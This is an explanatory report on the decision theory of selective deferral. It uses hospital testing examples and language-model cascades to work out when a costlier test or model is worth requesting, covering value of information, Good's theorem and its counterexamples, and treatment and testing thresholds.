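# Selective deferral: when a cheaper test is enough and when to request the costlier one

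## The decision problem: two tests, one action and a price

Selective deferral is a policy of giving every case the cheaper of two tests and requesting the costlier, more accurate one only when its result is worth the cost. For example, a patient comes to a hospital with worrying symptoms, and a blood test weakly suggests an illness that a drug can treat. A scan would give a clearer answer, but it costs money, means waiting half a day and exposes the patient to radiation. The doctor can treat the patient now, send the patient home now, or order the scan and decide after seeing the result.

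The same choice arises outside hospitals. A firm that answers customers' questions with a small language model can pass any of them to a larger model that costs more to run. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) describes such a cascade, in which a cheap model defers to an expensive one on low-confidence queries. People who build cascades call passing a question on "escalation", and it corresponds to a doctor ordering a scan.

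### The parts of the problem

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, list what a decision maker has to write down before analyzing a problem of this kind: the possible acts, the possible states of the world, the available experiments and their possible outcomes, a utility for each combination of these, and the probabilities. Here, the state is whether the patient is ill, which nobody can observe directly. The acts are to treat or not to treat. The experiment is the scan, which comes back positive or negative and is sometimes wrong.

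Utilities are numbers for how good or bad each combination of act and state would be. An ill patient who gets the drug recovers, and one who goes home without it may come to serious harm. A healthy patient who gets the drug suffers its side effects without any benefit. The decision depends on the benefit of treating someone who is ill and the harm of treating someone who is not, each measured as a difference in utility. These determine the action threshold, the probability of illness at which treating and not treating have equal expected utility (the average of the utilities, weighted by the probability of each state). A doctor with no further evidence should treat only if the probability of illness is above this threshold.

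The cheaper test is used to estimate the probability that the patient is ill. Suppose the blood result, read together with the symptoms, puts that probability at 20 percent. This is more informative than "negative" alone, because a patient at 20 percent and a patient at 1 percent could both test negative under a laboratory's cutoff and yet need different handling.

The price of the scan has to be on the same scale as the utilities, so somebody must decide how much health half a day's wait is worth. That decision is uncomfortable, but a hospital that declines to make it still sets a rate implicitly every time it orders or refuses a scan. Only the scan's additional price counts, because the blood test has already been done. In *Signed Rescue Routing* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the smaller of two language models took 12.8 milliseconds per question and the larger took 19.6. Once the smaller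 model has answered, consulting the larger adds the full 19.6 milliseconds, not the 6.8-millisecond difference. A system that always consults the larger model after the smaller one is therefore slower than one that uses only the larger model.

The doctor faces two decisions. The first is whether to give the drug based on the evidence in hand, which Raiffa and Schlaifer call terminal analysis. The second is whether to get more evidence before knowing what it will show, which they call preposterior analysis. This means working out the best act for each possible result, then averaging the expected values of those acts according to how likely each result is. Deferral is a decision of the second kind, so the doctor cannot use the scan's result to decide whether the scan was worth ordering.

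### What a result does to the probability

A diagnostic test is valuable for its ability to detect patients with disease and to exclude patients without it (McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein, 1975). Sensitivity is the share of ill people who test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative. To work out how likely a particular patient is to be ill given a test result, a doctor also needs the probability of illness before the test, which Bayes' rule combines with the test's sensitivity and specificity.

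Say the scan has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, and picture 100 patients whose blood test left them, like this one, at 20 percent. Twenty are ill, and the scan finds 18 of them. Eighty are healthy, and the scan wrongly flags 4. Of the 22 positive scans 18 belong to ill people, so a positive result lifts the probability from 20 to about 82 percent. Of the 78 negative scans 2 belong to ill people, so a negative result lowers it to about 2.6 percent. Written as a formula, for a positive result:

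P(ill | positive) = P(ill) × sensitivity / [P(ill) × sensitivity + P(healthy) × (1 − specificity)] = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04) ≈ 0.82

The calculation is correct only if the sensitivity it uses for the scan holds among patients with this blood result, and the figure in the manufacturer's leaflet may not. In *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies*, Aronsson, Rahbar and Chehreghani (2025) write the update so that the chance of each new result depends on both the true state and everything already observed. For example, if both tests tend to miss the same early, mild illness, the scan might find only 60 percent of the ill among patients whose blood looked nearly normal. It would then catch 12 of the 20 and miss 8, and a negative scan would leave the probability of illness at 9.5 percent (8 of 84) instead of 2.6 percent. A doctor whose threshold for stopping is 5 percent would then be wrong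 to stop after a negative scan.

Sensitivity and specificity are also less fixed than the example suggests. McNeil and colleagues point out that when a test reports a value on a continuous scale, one can move the cutoff to trade missed illness against false alarms. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* adds that the best cutoff varies with the patient's probability of illness before the test, and that a model that treats sensitivity and specificity as constants recommends too little testing.

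### Deferral and the policies at either end of it

Deferral means requesting the costlier test for a case and letting its result affect the decision. A scan ordered out of habit, for a patient already on a drug that the doctor does not intend to stop, has a price but is not deferral. A policy's deferral rate is the share of cases for which it requests the costlier test.

The acquire-all policy requests the costlier test for everyone, a deferral rate of 100 percent, while acquire-none requests it for no one, a rate of zero. Under acquire-none, the doctor still chooses which patients to treat, using the blood test as well as possible. A comparison in which the blood test is used badly will overstate the benefit of any policy that adds a scan. *RAISE* (2026), on costly signals for language models, assigns acquire-none a utility of zero. A policy's net utility is then the benefit it gains in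 the cases where it requests the signal, minus the price per request times the deferral rate.

The best policy may be to scan everyone, if the scan is nearly free and the illness is dangerous, or to scan no one, if the blood test already settles almost every case.

### Combining the results or replacing one with the other

The costlier result can be combined with the cheaper one or can replace it, and writing on the subject does not always distinguish the two. A doctor ordinarily combines them, and uses the scan to revise a probability already estimated from the blood test and the symptoms. In most model cascades, the larger model's answer replaces the smaller model's.

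The difference appears when the cheaper test has already given a probability close to 0 or 100 percent. Suppose the blood test gives each of 400 patients a 95 percent probability of illness, 380 of them are ill, and all 400 have the scan described above. The scan misses 38 of the ill patients and correctly clears 19 of the 20 healthy ones, so 38 of the 57 patients with negative scans are ill. A doctor who combines the two results puts their probability of illness at 67 percent and continues treatment unless the drug is harsh. If the scan alone decides, all 57 go home untreated, 38 of them wrongly. Treating all 400 is the right decision for 380 of them, while following the scan is right for 361. The scan is therefore the worse guide for these patients, though it may well be the better test across all the hospital's patients.

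Combining the two test results carries a guarantee that replacing one with the other does not. *Value of Information* (2017), a review of the statistical methods, gives the standard result that additional information is always expected to reduce the expected loss of the best decision, before counting its price, because someone who would do better without the result can ignore it. The guarantee holds on average, so individual patients can still be worse off, as the 4 healthy people with false alarms are. It also assumes that the doctor holds one definite probability. *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) considers clinicians who can give only a range of probabilities, and tests that cause dilation, meaning that the range widens whichever result comes back. If a clinician follows the usual protocol after such a test, testing lowers the value of the decision for at least one result and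 raises it for none, even when the test is free. A clinician who plans to disregard the harmful results loses only the price of the test.

Replacement can lower accuracy in a much more ordinary way, when the costlier test overturns a right answer. Wang and colleagues ran two open language models, Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-8B, on multiple-choice questions. The small model got 61.8 percent of the held-out questions right and the larger one 68.9 percent, a gain of 7.1 points. The larger model corrected a wrong answer on 12.4 percent of questions, which Wang and colleagues call a rescue, and overturned a right one on 5.3 percent, which they call a harm. On the rest, calling the larger model added cost without affecting accuracy. The expected gain in accuracy from deferring a question is thus the probability of a rescue minus the probability of a harm, which the chance that the small model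 is wrong only roughly approximates. Deferring only the questions that led to rescues would have raised accuracy to 74.2 percent, well above the larger model on its own.

The costlier model can also be less accurate. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports that a small specialized model was right on 92.7 percent of 1,218 test prompts, while the larger general model Gemma 4 31B-it was right on 87.5 percent. Deferring to Gemma on the tenth of prompts where the small model was least confident gave 93.4 percent, a difference of about eight prompts that the paper does not claim as an improvement. Deferring on half gave 87.7 percent. Replacing every answer with Gemma's (acquire-all) was therefore more than five points less accurate than replacing none (acquire-none), even before counting the cost of running Gemma.

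A third option, between these two arrangements, is to correct the purchased answer before using it. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, give the example of a weather model that tracks day-to-day changes well but always forecasts too high. Suppose the free forecast has an average squared error of 4 and the paid forecast is 3 degrees too high every day. The paid forecast's squared error is 9, so no one would buy it to use unchanged, but subtracting 3 degrees makes it perfect. Their method learns from past purchases a correction rule based on how far the purchased answer is from the free one, and fixes that rule before each purchase. On four test streams, it had a lower total cost, including fees, than seven methods that used the answers unchanged. The value of a costlier test, and therefore which cases should get it, depends on how the result will be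 used.

### What deferral is not

A system that abstains gives no answer. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) distinguishes abstention from deferral by what happens after the system declines to act. In learning to defer, the machine-learning problem of training a model to hand cases over, the case goes to a decision maker, usually a human expert, whose performance the researchers model explicitly. Abstention often means falling back on a default or withholding an automated intervention. In the hospital, abstention would be a laboratory report that reads "indeterminate", and the doctor would still have to decide whether to treat.

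*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes learning with abstention as the special case of deferral in which the cost is constant. If declining always costs the same, the system should decline the cases it is most likely to get wrong. The cost of deferral, however, depends on how well the costlier test does on each case. A question that both the small and the large model would get wrong is a good candidate for abstention, but deferring it wastes money.

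Active learning acquires labels, the true answers for some cases, to train a better model for later cases. Aronsson and colleagues contrast it with active feature acquisition, in which one acquires measurements for the case at hand, decides when to stop, and then predicts. Scanning a patient to decide about that patient is feature acquisition, whereas scanning two hundred patients so that the laboratory can learn to read its blood test better is active learning, and those patients may gain nothing from it. The same acquisition can serve both purposes. Montreuil and colleagues' method uses each answer it obtains for the current prediction and also to learn how to correct the next one.

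### Origins

*One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces the formal study of what information is worth to a decision back at least to David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments. Raiffa and Schlaifer turned it into a method for business decisions in 1961. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Howard worked out the most a company bidding for a contract should pay a clairvoyant, and showed that no real investigation could be worth more. In his example, knowing the lowest rival bid was worth 27 times as much as knowing the company's own costs. In 1970 C. K. Chow derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject a case instead of classifying it. Pauker and Kassirer developed a version for medicine in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold,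 treats without further tests above the higher one, and tests between them, using the result to decide whether to treat.

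## Working out what the costlier test is worth for one case

A doctor can work out what a scan is worth for one patient before ordering it, using the preposterior analysis introduced above. The calculation has five steps:

1. Find the best act on the present evidence and its expected utility.
2. Work out how likely each result of the scan is.
3. For each result, update the probability of illness and find the best act at the new probability.
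4. Average the expected utilities of those acts, weighting each by the chance of its result.
5. Subtract the expected utility found in step 1.

The remainder is the value of information, and the scan is worth ordering if that value exceeds the scan's price. *DECIDE-Lab* (Allenbrand, 2026), a framework for choosing laboratory tests, uses the same calculation but subtracts the price in step 4 and counts the wait for the result as part of it.

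Suppose that, compared with no treatment, treating an ill person gains 1 unit of utility and treating a healthy person loses 0.25. Treating someone whose probability of illness is p then has an expected utility of p − 0.25 × (1 − p). This is zero at p = 0.2, so the action threshold is 20 percent. Suppose also that the scan is a little better than before, with sensitivity and specificity both at 95 percent.

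Units like these can stand for money. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) calculates the benefit of treating an ill patient as the healthy years gained, multiplied by what the payer will spend on a healthy year, minus the cost of the treatment. The loss from treating a healthy patient is the value of the healthy years lost to side effects, plus the cost of the treatment. Say the payer will spend $50,000 on a healthy year and the drug costs $3,000. If the drug gives an ill person 0.46 of a healthy year and takes 0.04 of one from a healthy person, the benefit is $20,000 and the loss is $5,000. This matches the example's four-to-one ratio, with one unit worth $20,000. The threshold depends only on the ratio, but the value of a scan also grows with the size of the benefit and loss.

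### The calculation for two patients

Suppose 200 people each have a 10 percent probability of illness, based on their symptoms and blood test. Treating one of them without a scan has an expected utility of 0.10 − 0.225 = −0.125. Not treating has a utility of zero, so it is the better choice for now.

Of these 200 people, 20 are ill, and the scan finds 19 of them. It also wrongly flags 9 of the 180 healthy people. So 28 people, or 14 percent, get a positive result, and the probability that someone with a positive result is ill is 19/28, or 0.679. The doctor should treat them. Of the 172 people with negative results, one is ill, a probability of 0.006, and the doctor should not treat them. Treating the 28 gains 19 units for the ill and loses 2.25 for the healthy, a net gain of 16.75 units, or 0.084 per person scanned. Acting without the scan was worth zero, so the scan is worth 0.084 units,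 or $1,675 if a unit is worth $20,000.

Suppose 200 people each have a 90 percent chance of being ill. Treating all of them without a scan is worth an average of 0.875 per person. The scan misses 9 of the 180 who are ill and clears 19 of the 20 who are healthy. Of the 28 people with a negative result, 9 are ill, a probability of 0.32, which is still above the treatment threshold. The doctor should treat whatever the scan shows, and would have treated without it, so the scan is worth nothing.

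The scan's 95 percent accuracy does not change this, because sending all 28 home would lose 9 units of benefit to avoid 4.75 units of harm.

| | Person at 10 percent | Person at 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Best act now, and its expected utility | do not treat, 0 | treat, 0.875 |
| Chance of a positive result | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Probability of illness after a positive result | 0.679 (treat) | 0.994 (treat) |
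| Probability of illness after a negative result | 0.006 (do not treat) | 0.321 (treat) |
| Expected utility of deciding after the result | 0.084 | 0.875 |
| Value of the scan | 0.084 | 0 |
| Value of a perfect test | 0.10 | 0.025 |

A sufficiently more accurate scan would be worth something to the second person. If its sensitivity and specificity were equal, both would have to exceed about 97.3 percent for a negative result to bring the probability below 20 percent.

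### Why the result has to be able to change the action

Allenbrand proves the general rule that explains why the test is worth zero for the second patient. A test has a positive value, before subtracting its price, only if at least one of its possible results would change the act. The proof uses V(p), the best attainable utility when the probability of illness is p. Not treating is worth 0 at every probability, while treating is worth 1.25p − 0.25, a straight line that rises from −0.25 to 1. The doctor takes whichever is higher, so V(p) stays at zero up to 20 percent and then follows the treatment line. The maximum of several straight lines is always convex, meaning that it never bends downward.

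The proof also uses the fact that the probabilities after the test average to the probability before it. For the first patient, 0.14 × 0.679 + 0.86 × 0.006 = 0.10. If a doctor expects the scan to raise the probability on average, their current estimate is too low.

Jensen's inequality states that for a convex function, the average of its values at several points is at least its value at the average of those points. Applied to V, this gives:

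value = P(positive) × V(p after positive) + P(negative) × V(p after negative) − V(p) ≥ 0

On a graph, a straight line can join the two points on the curve that correspond to the two possible results. The value of the test is the height of that line above the curve at the patient's present probability. For the patient at 10 percent, the points lie on either side of the bend, at 0.6 and 67.9 percent, and the line passes 0.084 above the curve. For the patient at 90 percent, both points lie on the treatment line, so the line joining them runs along the curve and the value is zero. In general, the value is exactly zero if one act is best after every result, and positive if two results lead to different acts, each strictly the best after its result.

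The philosopher Frank Ramsey had drawn much the same picture in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a two-page manuscript from the 1920s published in 1990. Ramsey assumed that the decision-maker can adjust an act continuously, as a doctor adjusts a dose. The curve then bends everywhere, and any result that shifts the probability is worth something. The flat and straight stretches, where results are worthless, come from having only a few acts to choose from.

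So a test's value also depends on which acts are available. Suppose the hospital could also operate, and that operating is the best act only when the probability of disease is above 98 percent. A positive scan would raise the second patient's probability from 90 to 99.4 percent and change the best act from the drug to the operation, so the scan would now have some value, where before it had none. Allenbrand extends the rule to several competing diagnoses. The doctor's belief is then a list of probabilities, one for each diagnosis, and each act is best over some region of possible lists. A test has value if a result can move the belief from one region to another.

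### Valuing a test whose result the doctor always follows

Böttcher and Felder give a formula for the value of a test that is quicker to use than the five steps. With b for the benefit of treating an ill person, l for the loss from treating a healthy one, and Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, it is:

below the action threshold: p × Se × b − (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × l

at or above it: (1 − p) × Sp × l − p × (1 − Se) × b

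For the patient at 10 percent this gives 0.084, as before. For the patient at 90 percent it gives 0.024 − 0.045 = −0.021, although the true value is zero. The difference arises because Böttcher and Felder assume that the doctor treats after every positive result and withholds treatment after every negative one. The same assumption also fails for a person at 1 percent, who is still only 16 percent likely to be ill after a positive test. The doctor should not treat, so the scan is worth nothing, but the formula gives −0.003.

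If the formula gives a negative figure, that figure is correct for a ward that always sends home patients who test negative, or for a model cascade in which the larger model's answer always replaces the smaller one's. For a doctor who weighs the result against the earlier evidence, the value is the formula's figure or zero, whichever is higher.

Böttcher and Felder recommend a test only when its value minus its price is at least zero, so a negative figure never leads them to recommend a useless test. But if someone sums the formula over many patients to estimate the value of scanning everybody, the negative figures pull the total below what a sensible doctor would achieve. This makes any selective policy look better by comparison.

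The low-probability half of the formula predates the medical literature on it. Böttcher and Felder trace it to Charles Peirce, who used it in 1884 to calculate the average profit from predicting tornadoes. Peirce did not consider places where tornadoes are so likely that people would take precautions anyway.

### The value of a perfect test

A perfect test would identify every ill person and raise no false alarms. For the patient with a 10 percent chance of being ill, it would be worth 0.10, because one such person in ten is ill and would gain a unit from the drug. For the patient at 90 percent, it would be worth 0.025, because one such person in ten is well and would avoid losing 0.25 from the drug. These amounts are the value of perfect information, which Howard illustrated with a clairvoyant, and no real test can be worth more.

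A doctor can calculate the value of perfect information without knowing any test's accuracy. Below the action threshold, it is the probability of illness times the benefit of treatment, and above the threshold it is the probability of health times the harm of treatment. In the example, a perfect test is worth the most at the threshold of 20 percent, where its value is 0.20 units, or $4,000. If a biopsy cost $5,000, including its fee, delay and complications, the hospital could rule it out for every patient without knowing its accuracy. When a test costs less than the value of perfect information, the doctor still has to do the full calculation, because an imperfect test may be worth far less. For the patient with a 90 percent probability of illness, perfect information is worth 0.025 units and the scan is worth zero.

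Allenbrand shows that where a test already guides the decision, one more point of sensitivity is worth p × b / 100, and one more point of specificity is worth (1 − p) × l / 100. For the patient at 10 percent, a point of sensitivity adds 0.001 and a point of specificity 0.00225, so reducing false alarms is worth more than twice as much as finding more of the ill. The scan falls 5 points short on each measure, which accounts for the 0.016 gap between 0.084 and 0.10. Where the doctor would do the same after either result, small gains in accuracy are worth nothing.

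### When one test is better than another for everybody

In the early 1950s David Blackwell worked out when one test is at least as valuable as another for every decision and every starting probability. This holds exactly when someone could reproduce the other test's results by randomly scrambling the first test's results, without looking at the patient again. For example, reversing a randomly chosen one in nine of the scan's results gives a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 85 percent. Nobody should prefer that test to the scan at the same price, whatever the illness or drug. A perfect test is at least as valuable as any other because scrambling its results can reproduce those of any other test.

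Most pairs of tests have no such relation. Compare the scan with a test that has a sensitivity of 99 percent and a specificity of 80 percent. For the patient at 10 percent, the second test is worth 0.054, less than the scan's 0.084, because it raises four times as many false alarms. For the patient at 90 percent, the scan is worth nothing, but a negative result on the second test lowers the probability to about 10 percent. The doctor would then withhold the drug, so the second test is worth 0.011. Neither test is more informative in Blackwell's sense, so which one a hospital should use depends on the patient.

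### Good's theorem

The convexity proof shows that free information never makes a decision worse on average. This result is known as Good's theorem, after a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes the question behind it. A. J. Ayer had asked why a probability based on more evidence is a better guide to betting on a horse, if each probability is correct relative to the evidence it uses. Good answered that someone who can look at more evidence for free before betting expects to do at least as well as someone who bets at once.

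Good's proof does not need a graph. For the patient at 10 percent, let each entry in a table be the utility of an act after a given result, multiplied by the chance of that result:

| | Scan positive | Scan negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.084 | −0.209 | −0.125 |
| Do not treat | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A doctor who decides now must choose one row and accept its total, and the better total is 0. A doctor who decides after the scan can choose the better entry in each column, which gives 0.084 + 0. Choosing column by column is never worse than choosing one row for all the columns, since the doctor could always pick the same row each time. In symbols, with j for the acts, k for the results and f(j, k) for the entries:

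Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The two sides are equal only if one act is best in every column. Others found this before Good. Torsell shows that Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published a closely related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved a version in 1954.

Ayer's puzzle was about evidence one already has, while Good's proof is about collecting more. Good replied that consulting a record is itself an observation, and is worth making "provided that the cost is negligible". The guarantee therefore covers combining the two tests' results but not replacing one with the other, because replacement ignores a recorded result that is free to consult.

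Skyrms shows in *The Value of Knowledge* that the theorem also covers evidence less clear-cut than a positive or negative result, such as a radiologist's vague unease about a shadow. The person deciding need only regard the impression as a genuine way of learning, so that their probability today equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold afterwards.

### Where free information can hurt

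Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" and then examines the proof's assumptions. Skyrms lists several of them, including that making the observation must not affect the state of the world in any relevant way and that the same acts must still be available afterwards. Lou Costello breaks this condition in a film when he strikes a match to make sure it is dry. A biopsy that injures the patient also breaks it, as does a wait during which the illness gets worse. The usual remedy is to subtract these harms from the test's value.

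The person deciding must also be certain that they will update the probability with Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. Skyrms gives the example of a compulsive loser who updates perfectly and then picks the worst act available. More ordinary mistakes can also make a free test harmful. A doctor might take "95 percent accurate" to mean that anyone who tests positive is 95 percent likely to be ill. After a positive scan, that doctor would treat the person whose chance of illness was 1 percent beforehand, which makes the scan worth −0.003.

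Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that someone who is unsure of updating correctly can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information. How much this doubt matters depends on the patient. For a patient at 90 percent, the scan offers no gain, so even a small chance that the ward will send the patient home after a negative result is reason enough to refuse it. For a patient at 10 percent, the scan can be worth having despite considerable doubt. If the hospital swapped positive and negative results, the doctor would treat exactly the wrong people, and the scan would be worth −0.209. The patient would be better off without the scan only if the chance of a swap exceeded 29 percent.

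One can reply that the fault lies with the person, not the information. Neth answers that there are good reasons to be uncertain about one's own updating, so a rational person has to take the possibility of updating wrongly into account. Hospitals can address part of the problem by having the laboratory report the updated probability, not only the word "positive".

Good's proof assumes the doctor has one definite probability for each state. *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test*, discussed above, drops that assumption, and so does *When Ignorance is Bliss*. In the latter, Grünwald and Halpern argue that someone whose uncertainty is represented by a set of probabilities can be better off ignoring even relevant information.

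Suppose a patient's probability of illness is exactly 40 percent, so that treating now is worth 0.25. A free test measures a new marker that is high in half of such patients, but nobody knows whether a high reading makes illness more or less likely. The probability of illness given a high reading could be anything from 10 to 70 percent. The probabilities given high and low readings must average 40 percent, so if one is 10 percent, the other is 70. Whichever reading comes back, the doctor then knows only that the probability of illness is between 10 and 70 percent.

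A cautious doctor who judges each act by its worst case in the range would then not treat, because treating could be worth as little as −0.125. This is true whether the reading is high or low, so looking at the free marker reduces the value of the decision from 0.25 to 0.

A defender of single probabilities would reply that the range causes the problem, and that a doctor with no idea which way the marker points should stay at 40 percent after either reading and treat. A doctor who keeps the range could secure the 0.25 by deciding in advance to treat whatever the marker shows. But after the reading, the same cautious rule will recommend against treating, so the doctor has to be able to stick to a plan that no longer looks best.

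Some rules for avoiding risk also conflict with the theorem, though ordinary risk aversion does not. A person who refuses to bet $1,000 because losing it would hurt more than winning it would help has utilities that reflect this, so Good's proof still applies. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak to discuss a kind of caution that no choice of utilities can capture. In that theory, a gamble's value is its worst outcome plus each improvement on it, weighted by less than the chance of getting that improvement (in one version, by the square of that chance).

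A person has drawn one of 100 lottery tickets without seeing its number. Option A pays $1,000 whatever the ticket. Option B pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest. The person counts a dollar as a unit of utility and weights each additional $1,000 by the square of the chance of getting it. B is then worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000, or about 990, so the person prefers A. Someone now offers to reveal, for free, whether the ticket is among the first 11. If it is, B is worth (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653, and the person will switch to B. If it is not, both options pay $1,000. Accepting the offer therefore leads to the same payments as choosing B at the start, so the person would give up nearly $10 to avoid hearing the answer. Someone who maximizes the expected payment would have chosen B from the beginning, since it pays $1,090 on average, and loses nothing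 by listening.

Buchak's *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) attributes the refusal to the risk of misleading evidence. Evidence is misleading here if it leads a person to choose a worse act than they would have chosen without it, as the scan does for the 9 healthy people in the group at 10 percent who get false alarms. Under expected utility, the chance of a better act always compensates for that risk, but under Buchak's rule it may not.

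Campbell-Moore and Salow cite a proof by Peter Wakker that the conflict arises not only for Buchak's theory but for every theory that violates the sure-thing principle, under which outcomes shared by two options should not affect the choice between them. The proof assumes that people foresee their own later choices and cannot bind themselves. Someone who could commit to A in advance would be no worse off for hearing about the ticket, but they would also have no use for the information. Campbell-Moore and Salow call this way of saving the theorem somewhat trivial. They do not decide whether the kind of caution Buchak defends is rational. A hospital that applies one rule to thousands of patients has less reason for such caution than one patient deciding alone, because over that many cases the numbers of false alarms and detections come close to their averages.

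Philosophers also dispute the theorem in cases where an act is a sign of something it does not cause. Skyrms uses Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000 behind. Some theorists hold that the player should take only the closed box, because doing so is evidence that the money is there. Such a player would presumably refuse a free look inside before choosing, because after looking they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and becoming a person who takes both is evidence that the closed box is empty. Theorists who judge acts only by what they cause reply that looking does not change what is in the box. This problem arises for a scan only if the doctor's choice of treatment is itself evidence about who is ill.

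When other people react to what someone knows, free information can hurt even a person who reasons perfectly. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described the best-known case in 1971. Suppose that 10 people in a group of 100 will need a $50,000 operation, and nobody knows which ones. An insurer can cover each of them for about $5,000. If a free and perfect test identifies the 10 before anyone has bought a policy, the insurer will charge them the full $50,000 and the other 90 will not need cover. The average cost is still $5,000, but before the test each person faces a 10 percent chance of losing $50,000, the risk they wanted to insure against, instead of a certain $5,000 payment. All 100 would therefore vote beforehand to delay the test until they were insured.

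Good's theorem still holds here as stated, because the test removed an act that had been available before, buying cover at $5,000. People who buy their policies before taking the test get both the cover and the information. Hiding the results from the insurer works less well, because people who know they are ill will buy the most cover and push up the premium for everyone else.

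## Turning the value into cut-offs

A doctor who sees dozens of patients a day will not do a five-step calculation for each one. If the scan's accuracy and price and the drug's benefit and harm are the same for everyone, patients differ only in their probability of illness. The doctor can then do the calculation once and keep only the two thresholds of Pauker and Kassirer's method. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* calls the lower one the "testing" threshold (shortened to "test threshold" in this report) and the higher one the "test-treatment" threshold. The doctor orders the scan when the patient's probability of illness is between the two, a range called the testing interval.

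### Deriving the two thresholds

Each cut-off is a probability at which the value of the scan equals its price. One lies below the action threshold and the other above it, because the scan helps in a different way on each side.

Below the action threshold, the doctor would otherwise leave the patient untreated. The scan helps by finding ill people, who then get the drug, and it harms by raising false alarms. In the notation of Böttcher and Felder, its value equals its price when:

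p × Se × b − (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × l = lᴰˣ

The left side is the formula from the previous section, with b for the benefit of treating an ill person and l for the loss from treating a healthy one. The new symbol, lᴰˣ, is the price of the test ("Dx" is medical shorthand for diagnosis), which adds the fee to the value of any health the test costs the patient. If the scan's fee is $300 and the wait and radiation cost 0.002 of a healthy year, worth $100, its price is $400, or 0.02 units. Solving for p gives:

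test threshold = [(1 − Sp) × l + lᴰˣ] / [(1 − Sp) × l + Se × b]

Above the action threshold, the doctor would otherwise treat. The scan now helps by sparing healthy people the drug, and it harms by missing ill people who would have had it:

(1 − p) × Sp × l − p × (1 − Se) × b = lᴰˣ

test-treatment threshold = [Sp × l − lᴰˣ] / [Sp × l + (1 − Se) × b]

The action threshold itself, which Böttcher and Felder write as ρ, is l / (l + b), or 20 percent in the example.

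When the test is free, we can check these formulas with Bayes' rule. The test threshold is then 1.3 percent, and a positive scan raises that probability to exactly 20 percent. The test-treatment threshold is 82.6 percent, and a negative scan lowers it to exactly 20 percent. Outside these limits, no result would change what the doctor does. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023), a review of treatment decisions for tuberculosis, describes the two thresholds this way and adds that a costly or harmful test may not be worth doing for patients only just inside them. At a price of 0.02, for example, the test threshold rises to 3.4 percent. A positive scan raises that probability to about 40 percent, well above the 20 percent at which treatment becomes worthwhile, and the extra gain offsets the price.

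### The testing interval in the example

With b = 1, l = 0.25 and a scan that is 95 percent sensitive and specific, the test threshold is (0.0125 + price) / 0.9625 and the test-treatment threshold is (0.2375 − price) / 0.2875.

| Price of the scan | Test threshold | Test-treatment threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 percent | 82.6 percent |
| 0.02 ($400) | 3.4 percent | 75.7 percent |
| 0.05 ($1,000) | 6.5 percent | 65.2 percent |
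| 0.10 ($2,000) | 11.7 percent | 47.8 percent |
| 0.18 ($3,600) | 20 percent | 20 percent |

Adding another $200 to the scan's price raises the test threshold by about 1 point and lowers the test-treatment threshold by about 3.5 points, so the first people to lose their scan are mostly those who are probably ill. They would get the drug anyway, and a scan could only spare the healthy ones among them the fairly small harm of unnecessary treatment.

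The scan has its highest value at the action threshold, where it is worth ρ × (Se + Sp − 1) × b = 0.2 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.18. If the scan costs exactly that much, the two cut-offs meet at the threshold. If it costs more, the doctor should not order it for anybody.

Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013), in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, calculated thresholds for rapid malaria testing in clinics in rural Burkina Faso. In the rainy season, malaria caused 25.1 percent of fevers in patients aged five or over. Counting only deaths from the disease and from the drug, the testing interval ran from 3 to 60.9 percent, so nurses should have tested these patients. Bisoffi and colleagues then added the €2 cost of the drug and valued a death averted at €3,150. The action threshold rose from 7.1 to 52.5 percent, and the test was worth at most €0.64 to any patient, less than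 its €0.71 cost. On this calculation, nurses should neither test these patients nor give them that drug, because 25.1 percent is below the new action threshold.

With an older drug combination that cost €0.14, the action threshold was 10.3 percent and the test's maximum value fell to €0.24, so it was best to give all these patients the drugs without testing. When a treatment is cheap and safe, a test that prevents unnecessary treatment saves very little.

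Both formulas use one fixed pair of values for sensitivity and specificity, and this simplification causes the undertesting that Mungan describes. In the example, suppose the radiologist can read the same scan more strictly for people who are probably healthy, with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99 percent. At a price of 0.02, the test threshold then falls from 3.4 to 2.5 percent. If a more lenient reading for people who are probably ill has a sensitivity of 99 percent and a specificity of 85 percent, the test-treatment threshold rises from 75.7 to 86.5 percent.

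### Being uncertain and being worth testing

In the example, the wrong people get the scan if doctors follow the natural rule of ordering it when they are unsure whether the patient is ill.

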